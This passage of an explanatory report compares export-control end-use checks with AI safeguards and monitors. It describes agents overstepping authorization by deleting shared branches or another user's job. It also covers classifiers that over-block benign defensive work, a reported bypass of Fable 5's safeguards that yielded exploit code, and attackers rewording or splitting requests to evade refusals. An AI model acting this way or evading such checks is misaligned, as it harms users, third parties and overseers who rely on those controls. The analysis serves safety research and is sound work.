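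The second layer of control covers items that are not on any list. An exporter can send an ordinary lathe to most countries without a licence, but needs one if it knows that the lathe is for making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or certain missiles. For some countries, further rules cover military uses. Other rules depend on the user. BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign companies and people, and exporters often need a licence to send them even an ordinary item. This list is easy to apply because exporters only have to look up a name, but a listed company can buy through another company with a different name.

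### What counts as knowing

Customers almost never admit that they plan a forbidden use, so the export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness when an exporter consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them, for example by telling its sales staff not to ask what a machine is for.

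BIS makes this workable with a list of red flags. In one example, a small bakery orders sophisticated computers. Other red flags are offering cash for an expensive item, turning down routine installation and training, and giving a freight forwarder (a company that arranges shipping for others) as the final destination. The exporter can generally rely on what the customer says unless there is a red flag. In that case, the exporter has to ask about it, and if the answers don't resolve it, the exporter should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS.

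A red flag is a reason to ask questions but doesn't count as knowledge by itself, because the probability of a forbidden use can still be low. Suppose one buyer in 1,000 plans a forbidden use, and such buyers are 20 times as likely as others to refuse installation. A refusal then raises the probability of a forbidden use to only about 2%. A second, independent red flag of the same strength would raise it to 29%, and a third to 89%. But refusing both installation and training may count as little more than one red flag, since a firm with its own engineers needs neither.

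BIS can also tell an exporter directly that a particular product, customer or destination needs a licence. The exporter then doesn't have to infer anything, because the government has made the judgment, perhaps using intelligence that it can't share with a private company. In August 2022 the government gave Nvidia such a notice about selling its most powerful AI chips to China, and in June 2026 it issued an export directive on two of Anthropic's AI models.

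### Two visits to one machine

Suppose a US manufacturer wants to sell a listed five-axis machine to a company abroad that says it makes pumps for food factories. The manufacturer applies to BIS for a licence and lists the buyer, the end user, any intermediaries and the intended use. Other departments can also review the application, and they take disagreements to an interagency process. BIS can approve the sale with conditions. At this point BIS has a written record of what the parties have said, including any lies.

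BIS may then order a pre-license check, in which an official visits the buyer. The official can see whether the company exists at its stated address, whether it has a workshop and people who understand the machine, and whether it makes enough pumps to need one. A front company with a rented desk will probably fail, but a genuine pump maker will probably pass even if it also has an undisclosed contract with a missile factory or plans to resell the machine.

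After delivery, BIS may order a post-shipment verification. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes the steps. A specialist in the US picks the shipment, tries to get documents such as the licence, the invoice and pictures of the product from the exporter, and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer then goes to the site, looks for the item, collects evidence and writes a trip report. A matching serial number establishes that the item was at the site on the day of the visit.

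The officer can also look at what the machine is cutting, but that is weaker evidence because the company may know about the visit in advance. It could easily take a missile part off the machine the evening before, but would have much more trouble retrieving a ten-tonne machine it had already sold abroad. A visit is thus better at establishing where a machine is than what it is for. Some manufacturers fit a sensor that locks the machine if anyone moves it. This extends the evidence about location beyond the day of the visit, but doesn't show what the machine will be cutting next month.

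The officer recommends one of three ratings. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company wouldn't cooperate or because nobody could establish what had happened to the item. Definitions of "favorable" differ. According to the Inspector General, it means the end user is using the item in full compliance with the licence and the regulations. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office on firearms exports, says it means the checked party is considered a reliable recipient of US goods. A short visit is weak evidence for GAO's forecast about the company, and weaker evidence for the Inspector General's claim, which covers everything the company is doing with the item.

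A favorable rating may also apply to someone other than the final user. GAO notes that officials can check any party to a transaction. A check on a freight forwarder might confirm that it passes items on properly without establishing where they end up.

The Commerce Department found several cases in which people had later diverted or misused legally exported guns. In one, a gun licensed for one country was taken across a border and used in a political assassination. In 2024 the department cut the usual life of a firearms licence from four years to one, because conditions abroad can change quickly. It also adopted a presumption against licences for non-government buyers in 36 high-risk countries. Officials no longer had to judge each gun shop's intentions from the start, but honest shops in those countries lost their supply unless the exporter could show that a sale was safe. The government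 reversed most of these changes in 2025.

It also matters who does the check. During the two years that the Inspector General audited, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst posted in ten places, and two US-based agents who travelled to other countries. Where BIS has no officer, it may ask Commerce's International Trade Administration, whose main job is to promote American exports, to do the check. GAO describes how the trade agency's staff might introduce a US gun company to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect the same distributor, knowing that a bad result could stop the sales. The two agencies had no guidance on keeping these duties apart. GAO didn't show that any particular check was biased, but in such a case the person judging whether the distributor's story is believable would have helped arrange the business, and that could affect their judgment.

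### The audit of checks on Russia and Belarus

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, BIS restricted a wide range of exports to Russia and Belarus. Direct sales became rare, so the main worry was goods that went to a third country first. The Inspector General examined how well BIS looked for them between October 2021 and September 2023. BIS carried out 676 checks in those two years that it recorded as mainly about Russia or Belarus:

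| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 |

The auditors reviewed 157 of the checks: all 38 unfavorable ones, all 94 unverified ones, and 25 favorable ones picked by judgment. They interviewed the eight specialists who had chosen the shipments and the supervisors who approved the ratings. They worked from records and didn't repeat any visits, so the audit can show that a rating lacked support but not that it was wrong.

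The first problem was how specialists selected transactions to check. BIS has targeting guidelines, but one specialist wasn't familiar with them and most of the others didn't indicate whether they used them. One searched transactions up to 12 months old, while another searched up to five years back. None had assessed which transactions in their region carried the most risk, and they kept no record of the analysis behind their choices. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand and with spreadsheets, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". An audit in 2020 had already found that specialists used different methods, and BIS had agreed to write procedures. The guides it then wrote explained how to enter data but didn't cover how to find risky shipments.

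For 111 of the 157 checks, or 71%, the case system didn't contain the shipping records or other evidence behind the rating. Specialists produced more documents for 79 of these when the auditors asked. For seven, they couldn't find any documents, not even the trip report. Supervisors set the final ratings, sometimes without seeing the photographs, emails or shipping papers that the visitor had collected. The 71% isn't an estimate for all 676 checks, because the auditors reviewed every bad result but only 25 of the 544 good ones. The small sample of good results is unfortunate, because a mistaken good rating is the error that lets a diverted shipment through.

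BIS didn't always follow up on bad results. Its rules require an investigative lead after an unfavorable check, but 7 of the 38 had none. After an unverified check, specialists must put the parties on an internal watch list, which leads to closer screening of future licence applications. The Inspector General found that they had left 15 of the 94 off the list. They added another 23 over a year after closing the check, in one case after 706 days, and added 19 only after the auditors asked.

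BIS can also put a company it can't verify on a public Unverified List, which warns other exporters. It did so after 8 of the 94 unverified checks. Listing is optional, but specialists said they should have nominated the company in 19 of the other cases. One company that had supposedly received goods in Hong Kong didn't respond to the request for a visit and had no premises there. The official who handled the check recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover. Other exporters therefore got no public warning, even though the check had worked as well as anyone could expect.

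The Inspector General also planned to assess how well BIS punishes violators, but dropped the assessment because only 7 of the 290 relevant cases had closed. Such cases generally take four or five years.

BIS accepted four of the six recommendations. It rejected a study of what better software would cost because it was already working on the software. It also declined to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a fixed number would push staff to rush. The Inspector General replied that BIS already sets annual targets for checks. A quota could well make staff rush, but without an estimate of how many checks are enough, it's hard to say what 676 checks achieved.

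According to the audit, officers check less than 1% of exported items each year. BIS objected, fairly, that most US exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many, such as farm products, don't carry this kind of risk. The share of high-risk shipments that BIS checks would be much more informative, but the audit doesn't give it.

### What a failure rate measures

BIS defended its checks by pointing out that almost 20% of those on Russia and Belarus were "non-favorable", meaning unfavorable or unverified. The Inspector General's office wrongly called all of these results unfavorable when it summarized BIS's letter. Only 38 of the 676 checks, or 5.6%, found signs of a violation. Another 94, or 13.9%, were unverified. The companies in those 94 checks may have included both fronts and honest firms that an officer couldn't get access to.

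Neither percentage estimates how much diversion there is, because BIS picks the shipments that look risky. Suppose that it checks 200 of 10,000 shipments and finds 30 diverted, a rate of 15%. The overall rate is

$$0.02 \times 15\% + 0.98 \times u$$

where *u* is the rate among the 9,800 shipments that nobody checked. If the specialists chose brilliantly and found every diverted shipment, *u* is zero and the overall rate is 0.3%. If they chose no better than chance would have, the overall rate is about 15%. The checks themselves can't distinguish between these cases, because only the checked shipments have a result. All of this assumes that every check gives the right answer. If some of the favorable ratings are wrong, the rate is too low even for the shipments that BIS checked.

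Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The share of checks rated unfavorable rose from about 1% in fiscal 2022 to 7% in fiscal 2023. More goods may have been going to Russia, specialists may have become better at picking suspicious buyers, or officers may have rated similar evidence more severely. A high rate suggests that targeting is working only if it exceeds the rate officers would find in shipments picked at random.

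The State Department's programme for military exports, called Blue Lantern, raises the same problem. Embassy employees do most of the checks, which involve visiting foreign buyers before or after a sale, and the department reports the results to Congress each year. It also chooses cases by risk, so if a quarter of a year's checks came back unfavorable, that would not mean that foreigners were misusing a quarter of American arms exports. Unfavorable rates are also not a sound basis for ranking Blue Lantern against BIS, because the two check different goods and choose them differently.

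### Chips that stay where they are

A machine tool has to be in the same place as the person using it, but a customer can rent an AI chip over the internet from another continent. The chip's owner can also replace one customer with another in an afternoon, without moving the chip or changing its technical specification.

For years, US export rules applied to hardware. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. From November 2023, companies headquartered in China needed a licence to receive advanced chips even at their offices elsewhere, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).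 But a Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips for a Malaysian subsidiary could still rent them from a Malaysian data centre.

Another company may also conceal who the renter is. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, relays a *New York Times* report that the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. If the report is right, an officer sent to verify the shipment could have found every chip in its rack without learning that Speedmatrix was running them for Alibaba. Evidence of that arrangement would have been in contracts, payments and login records.

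A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter has "knowledge" that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers indirect access, so renting through a middleman doesn't avoid it.

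*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022, or fewer of its newer ones. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work as a single system. A customer who rented 500 H100s from each of three unconnected data centres would apparently stay below it, much as a buyer can split a DNA order among suppliers. Splitting the chips this way makes it harder to train one large model, but interferes much less with running many copies of a finished one.

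The rule also deals with uses that are acceptable on delivery but have changed into forbidden ones a year later, which a post-shipment visit can't do. If a data centre starts providing that much computing power to a covered company after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports.

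BIS says it wants to stop foreign rivals from training and running AI models that could help with weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation. That is a concern about purpose, but the test it chose is mainly about who the customer is. The rule requires a data centre to investigate a customer's headquarters and ownership, which it can do, whereas it would have great difficulty finding out what the customer intends to do with a model. As a result, the licence requirement also covers Chinese companies with harmless plans, which have to rely on BIS's case-by-case review. It may also miss a company with harmful plans whose owners are nominally based elsewhere.

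For five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, the rule relies on location instead. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. There is an exemption for companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the US and meet reporting requirements. An exporter can apply a location test without guessing who will log in to use the chips.

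Officials can verify exported hardware more directly than they can verify who uses it. A January 2026 rule on selling certain chips to China requires an independent laboratory in the US to test each product's performance (Federal Register, 2026). For remote users, the rule relies on the recipient's own procedures for checking its customers, so the Bureau of Industry and Security has to trust the recipient's account of who is using the chips.

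The November rule makes one exception based on use, for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS exempted these systems because it thinks they don't pose the same threat. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent thousands of chips abroad to recommend products. The same chips could train a language model overnight, so a data centre that relies on the exemption needs a way to know what its customer is running.

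## Can an AI safeguard separate harmful from harmless versions of the same request?

A company that runs an AI model can see more of a request than a DNA supplier or an export officer can. The user describes the task in ordinary language, often with a reason, and the company's software can read all of it before the model answers. The company can also have the model leave out the dangerous part of an answer, which nobody can do with a machine tool. But the company usually knows the user's reason only from what the user typed.

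### Safe completion

Older safeguards mostly made a model choose between answering and refusing. Both choices are bad for a dual-use request, because answering helps the attackers who ask and refusing denies help to everyone else. In 2025 OpenAI researchers proposed safe completion, which applies the safety test to the answer instead of the user. The model helps as much as it can but leaves out details that would enable harm.

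*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently 20 models separate harmful from harmless versions of the same request. Its benchmark has 115 sets of prompts, and every prompt in a set asks for help with the same task. Each set has a benign version, a malicious version, and a dual-use version that gives no clear sign of the user's purpose. It also has four paraphrases of the dual-use version, which brings the total to 805 prompts. The researchers matched the three versions in topic, detail and difficulty as closely as they could. Without this matching, a model might seem to respond to intent when it was responding to some other difference, such as the malicious prompts being more technical.

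A hypothetical set of three requests might concern phone-tracking apps. In the benign version, the user wants to check their own phone for one. In the malicious version, the user wants to secretly install one on a partner's phone. In the dual-use version, the user asks how these apps stay hidden and gives no reason. A good model would answer the benign request fully, refuse or redirect the malicious one, and give limited help with the dual-use one.

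OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. Four computer science students then reviewed the sets and accepted the intent of all the benign and malicious prompts and about 98% of the dual-use ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the answers for helpfulness and harm, even though it was one of the models being tested.

The benchmark measures safety in two ways. Mean safety is the share of all answers that were safe, and triplet safety is the share of sets in which the model answered all three versions safely. Suppose a model gives 60 unsafe answers across 100 sets, so its mean safety is 80%. Its triplet safety is also 80% if those answers all come from the same 20 sets, but only 40% if they come from 60 different sets. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar mean safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety.

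A model that refused everything would score 100% on both measures, so Uppaal and colleagues also measured utility. Utility is how helpful an answer is on a scale from 0 to 1, with unsafe answers counting as 0. The best model, GPT-5.4, had a mean utility of 0.56, and the average across models was 0.42. These scores are better than they look, because a third of the prompts are malicious and a safe answer to those often can't help much. A model that answered the other prompts perfectly and gave no help with the malicious ones would score 0.67.

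Most of the room for improvement is in the dual-use prompts, where average utility was 0.48. Models lost points there mainly by giving unsafe answers and much less by being too cautious. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use version safely, the dual-use answer was only 0.04 less useful.

The researchers also sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by approach. Outright refusals were very rare. About 22% of answers stayed on the requested topic but kept to generalities, and the grader judged 58% of these unsafe, compared with 52% of the answers that did what the user asked. In over half of cases, the model gave a concrete answer to a safer version of the request, and the grader judged only 19% of these unsafe. In the phone example, a vague answer might list the ways tracking apps escape notice, and a stalker could learn what to look for from that list even without instructions.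 A reframed answer might explain how to find and remove such an app.

Part of this difference may come from the prompts, since the models chose their own approach and some requests are easier to reframe than others. The grader was also least reliable on dual-use prompts. In a check on 120 prompts, its harm scores for the dual-use ones differed from the students' average by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while a single student differed from the other three by 0.56. Such errors probably don't explain the gap between 58% and 19%, but they might explain the gap between 58% and 52%.

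Small changes in wording also affected safety. Across five wordings of the same dual-use prompt, models responded safely every time in 53% of cases, unsafely every time in 21%, and inconsistently in 25%. The paraphrases kept the meaning and the ambiguity, so a model judging purpose should have behaved the same way each time. An attacker could therefore reword a request until it worked.

Models gave some unsafe answers even though they could recognize the risk. Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked that model what kind of answer would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often recommended a limited answer or a refusal for prompts it had answered in unsafe detail.

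### What a stated purpose is worth

The users in OpenSafeIntent are invented, and their intent is whatever the prompt suggests. The benchmark therefore tests whether models respond well to a declared purpose, and can't show whether they would detect a concealed one. A real stalker who knew how the model behaved could send the benign version and get the same answer as anyone else who sent it.

Some answers help a user who lies about their purpose more than others do. Instructions for finding a tracking app on one's own phone are not much use to someone who wants to install one on another person's. But an exploit requested for testing one's own server will work just as well on someone else's similar server. It is therefore much safer for a model to take the user's word in the phone case than in the server case. Reframing a request as one about removing tracking apps is safer for the same reason,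 since the answer does little harm even if the user was lying.

Stated bad intent is strong evidence of a harmful purpose, as with the user who wanted to wipe a former employer's payroll system. Stated good intent is much weaker evidence, because anyone can claim to be running an authorized test. A safeguard can therefore refuse people who state a harmful purpose without giving extra help to people who state a good one.

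### Judging the technical content

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that refusals should depend on what a request would do technically, not on the stated reason. They describe two requests for identical actions: searching a company's cloud storage for files that seem to contain passwords or keys, copying them elsewhere, and clearing a day of access logs. Only the preambles differed, but three leading models refused one request and complied with the other. Linder and colleagues consider this inconsistent, because even an openly malicious preamble doesn't change what the request would do technically.

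Under OpenSafeIntent's standard, a model should behave differently when the stated intent changes. Refusing a user who announces a malicious purpose is reasonable on either approach. But the models' compliance with the other request in the example is worrying, because someone stealing the passwords could have sent it too.

Most of the researchers work at Irregular, an AI security company. They asked cybersecurity experts to write benign, dual-use and malicious requests and to rate them while deliberately ignoring any stated intent. This led to five dimensions:

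| Dimension | What it measures | Rating of the cloud-storage request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user is hostile | Moderate |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would supply | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Limited |
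| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often people with honest reasons ask for this | Low |

The experts refined the dimensions by looking for similar requests that might deserve different decisions. For example, a user might ask for help making a program start automatically on a Windows computer or on a particular kind of Cisco network device. Three existing ways of classifying attacks put both requests in the same category. The experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, more technically demanding and less common among legitimate users.

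A company would then need a policy that turns the ratings into decisions. The strictest example policy from Linder and colleagues allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Under this policy, an AI would refuse to help secure a company's domain-name settings, because the experts rated that request as medium risk. The researchers acknowledge that the policy is too restrictive and leave the choice of policy to each organization.

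The framework still uses some evidence about purpose. Linder and colleagues treat a request that legitimate users rarely make as a weak sign of malice, but note that many legitimate tasks are rare too. They also suggest estimating how often malicious users make the same request. Comparing the two frequencies would give the odds that a typical sender is legitimate, though it couldn't distinguish one sender from another.

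The researchers admit several limits. Experts have to rate the requests by hand, and they sometimes disagree, for example about how much experience a task requires. Their estimates of how often legitimate users make a request are especially subjective because the experts have worked in different organizations. The ratings also don't distinguish between explaining how to do something and doing it for the user.

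Judging a request by its technical content protects against a false reason, but the framework looks at one request at a time, so an attacker can split a job into pieces that each seem minor. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* gives the example of GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025. Suspected state-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's coding tool to try to break into about thirty organizations.

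### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic also starts from the type of activity in the cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Its classifiers are smaller AI systems that check what users ask for and what the model produces. When they block a request, a less capable model answers it instead. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
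|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

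The prohibited category includes some things defenders do regularly, such as testing whether an attack can get past antivirus software. Anthropic prohibits them anyway because they have a high potential for harm and are common in real attacks.

High-risk dual use includes the everyday work of hired security testers. Anthropic writes that context separates the legitimate case from the harmful one: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The classifiers for Fable 5 are meant to block this work without assessing that context, until the company has better ways to limit access to people it knows are trustworthy.

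One of the boundaries depends on what other AI models can do. Fable 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, but the classifiers aim to block searches for those that only Fable 5 could find. A request could therefore become acceptable because a competitor released a better model, even though the request and the user's purpose stayed the same.

The classifiers also block many requests that Anthropic would prefer to allow, including a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones. The company calls this a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so harmful requests are less likely to be allowed.

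A margin like this can block many harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and that a wider margin cuts the miss rate from 5% to 1% but raises the false positive rate from 1% to 5%. The classifier then stops four more harmful requests and blocks about 4,000 more harmless ones. The wider margin is worthwhile only if letting through a harmful request does about 1,000 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. That could easily be true of help with a serious cyberattack, especially since the blocked user still gets an answer from a weaker model.

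When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all topics, so the safeguards probably triggered more often for people who work in security. TechSpot reports that a later version, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 55.8% on a test of command-line coding, while Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9%. The gap is a rough sign of how much the stricter safeguards reduce performance, but this one benchmark may not be typical.

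### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted organizations. On June 12 the US government put export controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw.

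The export controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A rule based on nationality is in principle easier to apply than one based on purpose, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

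Anthropic believed the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. The company found that several less capable models, including ones from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but comparing Fable 5 with other available models is a sensible way to judge how much the bypass would have helped an attacker.

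The dispute was about how dangerous the model's output was, not the Amazon researchers' purpose. A safety margin makes such disputes more likely, because when a company deliberately blocks harmless requests, getting past the safeguards doesn't show that someone reached anything dangerous.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. Anthropic's published draft considers how much a bypass gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. For example, a bypass that let a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, would have rated as severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. The same bypass would rate as informational today, because every scanner detects it.

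Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that this classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Katie Moussouris, who co-authored the international standards on handling vulnerabilities, criticised this change in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She points out that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can use foreign models or ones they run themselves. She compares this to the 1990s, when US export controls led software makers to ship weak encryption that attackers could break.

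Anthropic's own tests support her argument about this bypass. If weaker models could find the same flaws, blocking the technique in Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers and made defenders' work harder. Her argument is less convincing for abilities that only the strongest models have, because attackers can't get those elsewhere. The wider margin may help protect those abilities, since a bypass that gets only partway through the margin doesn't unlock anything very dangerous.

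### Why the false positives fell

Anthropic has since reduced the number of harmless requests that its safeguards block. It may have done this by getting better at recognising users' purposes, or by changing which types of activity it allows.

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that beneficial and harmful work in biology can look very similar. For instance, the scientists who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril first isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A malicious user can exploit this similarity by presenting a dangerous task as ordinary research.

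In August the company retrained the biology classifier on rewritten rules that describe the permitted uses in much more detail. In testing, the retrained classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 can now help users interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms, learn biology and carry out many clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug development.

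This improvement came from redrawing the permitted types. Anthropic writes that the classifier has become better at discerning subtle differences between benign and dual-use questions, but these are differences in what the user asks for. An honest virologist's dual-use questions still fall outside the permitted types. The 85% figure counts every request that the safeguards redirected, including those they redirected correctly. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which is a weaker assurance than a measured miss rate.

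The cybersecurity figures are harder to interpret. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports Anthropic's claim that changes introduced with Fable 5.1 in September cut false positives by 60%. At the same time, Anthropic allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Suppose a classifier had been blocking 1,000 harmless requests a day, and 600 of them were searches for such vulnerabilities. Allowing those searches would cut false positives by 60%, even if the classifier were no better at identifying a user's purpose. It would also let through any attacker who made the same request.

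The change in what is allowed may not explain the whole reduction. Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than Fable 5, so Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin, which by itself would tend to increase false positives. The classifiers may therefore also have become better at recognising types of activity. The published figures don't separate the two effects, and neither requires a classifier to recognise purpose.

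Anthropic defines a false positive as blocking a use that the classifier is not intended to block. Stopping a hired tester from writing an exploit doesn't count as one, because the classifier is supposed to block exploit development by anyone. It would count as a mistake if the classifier were judged on whether it allows legitimate work. The 60% reduction therefore doesn't show whether the safeguards have become better at telling hired testers from thieves.

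Redrawing types can still help a lot. Patients who want to understand a blood test far outnumber people who could use the answer in a weapon, so a company can allow that type of request without judging each person's purpose. The method works less well for exploits, since a hired tester and a thief may ask for the same one. The latest version, which Anthropic released in November, keeps the same division. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the version for everyone, while organizations doing beneficial cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

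### Reading the whole conversation

Since June, Anthropic has also had Claude assess entire conversations, which could help detect attackers who split a task into small requests. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. After each answer, the system prompts the model to assess the safety of the conversation so far. The assessment covers whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

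With Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. If the stronger classifier would flag one conversation in 1,000, it would flag only about 7% of the conversations that the method flags. The method's flags could still help in choosing which conversations to examine more closely, and Zhang and colleagues report that the method has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

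These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, not with what users intended. If a thief claims to be a hired tester and both systems classify the conversation as harmless, it counts as correctly cleared.

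## Can a monitor tell whether an AI agent's action was authorized?

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task itself, for example by running commands on the user's computer. Overseeing a chatbot involves guessing what a stranger will do with an answer. An agent's user is often authorized to use the computer, so the overseer has to judge whether the agent is doing what the user asked. The hired tester's contract was in a filing cabinet, but the user's instructions to an agent are in the same record as its actions. A monitor can therefore compare each action with at least part of what was authorized.

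A monitor has trouble telling whether an action was authorized because people write short instructions. Someone who types "fix the login page" leaves the agent to choose dozens of steps, most of which the instruction doesn't mention.

### Cleaning up old branches

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own agents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a software project. Programmers keep some branches on their own machines and share others through a server, where colleagues can build on them. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern.

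A monitor can tell the type of this action from the command, which deletes branches on a shared server. The purpose is fairly clear too, since the agent was trying to tidy up, as the user had asked. But the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. "Old" is also vague, because it could mean branches whose changes are already in the main version, or branches that nobody has touched for a while, including those of a colleague on leave. Even with the user's exact words, the monitor can't tell whether the deletion was authorized. The agent's login allowed the deletion, which doesn't settle the question either, although some legal tests for authorization would give that a lot of weight.

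Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. Scott Moulton made a similar mistake when he scanned a rival's server to protect an emergency-call system. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's. The user hadn't specified the target in either example, so the agent chose it itself.

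Even when an instruction is precise, the user may lack the authority to give it. A user who writes "delete all of my colleague's branches on the server" has clearly given the agent permission, but may have no right to delete a colleague's work. A monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's words can check whether the user gave permission, but not whether the user was entitled to give it.

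### How auto mode decides

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that many had stopped reading them. In 2026 it introduced auto mode, in which a classifier makes most of these decisions.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode lets the agent read files freely and edit those inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes later. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which is itself a language model.

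The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations because they might lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It also removes everything the agent has read, since an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file. But without this information, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up.

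Anthropic's classifier got worse at judging overeager actions when it also received the agent's explanations and command results, though a perfect classifier could ignore the extra information. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and makes it harder for the agent to influence the decision by how it frames its actions.

Under its instructions, the classifier must treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Serving the user's goal isn't enough to authorize an action, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. The user never mentioned the server, so under this rule the classifier should block the branch deletion without working out what the user had in mind.

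An agent that needed explicit permission for every detail would be useless, so the classifier first checks the action against more than twenty rules about types of activity. These include destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security, and changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. The rules make exceptions for routine steps, such as installing software that the project already lists. So the type of an action largely determines when its authorization matters.

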